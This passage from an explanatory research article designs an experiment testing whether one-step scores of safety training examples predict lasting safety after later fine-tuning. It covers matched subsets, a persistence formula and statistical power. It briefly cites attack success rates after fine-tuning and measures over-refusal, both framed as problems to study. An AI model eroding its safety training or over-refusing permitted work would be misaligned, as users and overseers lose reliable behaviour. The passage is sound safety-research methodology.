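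### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would start with one model and a varied pool of safety examples, including short refusals, reasoned refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, and admissions of mistakes. Before any training, researchers would give each example a single-step score, using a target set that covers all these behaviours. They would then pair high-scoring subsets with low-scoring ones and train a separate copy of the model on each subset.

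The subsets would need the same number of examples and tokens. *LoX* (2025) found that after later fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 33% for a model aligned on 22,500 examples and 15% for one aligned on 65,600. A difference in size could therefore be mistaken for a difference in lasting value. The subsets would also need a similar mix of examples, so that complementarity among examples doesn't distort the comparison.

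Every copy would next train on the same further data in the same order. One version of the experiment could use harmless mathematics, another preference training for helpfulness, and a third a small share of harmful examples. The researchers would measure refusals, over-refusals and honesty immediately after the safety training, and again after perhaps 100, 1,000 and 10,000 further steps. If the single-step score favours subset P over subset Q, the results could fall into four patterns:

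| Better subset at first | Better subset later | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| P | P | The score ranked them correctly at both horizons |
| P | Q | The score was too short-sighted |
| Q | Q | The score was wrong from the start, so its horizon isn't the main problem |
| Q | P | The score predicted a delayed benefit, or was right by chance |

Only the second pattern, repeated over many pairs of subsets, would establish that a short horizon caused the misranking. The evidence would be stronger if a multi-step score for the same examples correctly predicted the later order.

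The researchers should also report how much of the initial benefit survives. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) provides a measure for this:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

If a model's safety score is 40 after helpfulness training alone, 90 after safety training alone and 75 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, then 35 of the 50 points gained from safety training, or 70%, have persisted. A subset of safety examples that did little at first could have high persistence and still leave the model less safe than another subset would, so the raw safety scores matter too.

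Researchers could test the examples' value in new situations by keeping the number of training steps fixed and changing the safety test, for example from chat refusals to the actions of an agent that can send emails or edit files. They could then rescore the examples with agent tasks in the target set to check whether the original score had the wrong target.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If a model's refusal rate varied by 3 percentage points between seeds, a standard test would need about 17 runs per subset to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, which is roughly Pharmacist's lead over random selection. Detecting an 8-point difference, like the one Lu and colleagues found, would take only about four runs per subset.
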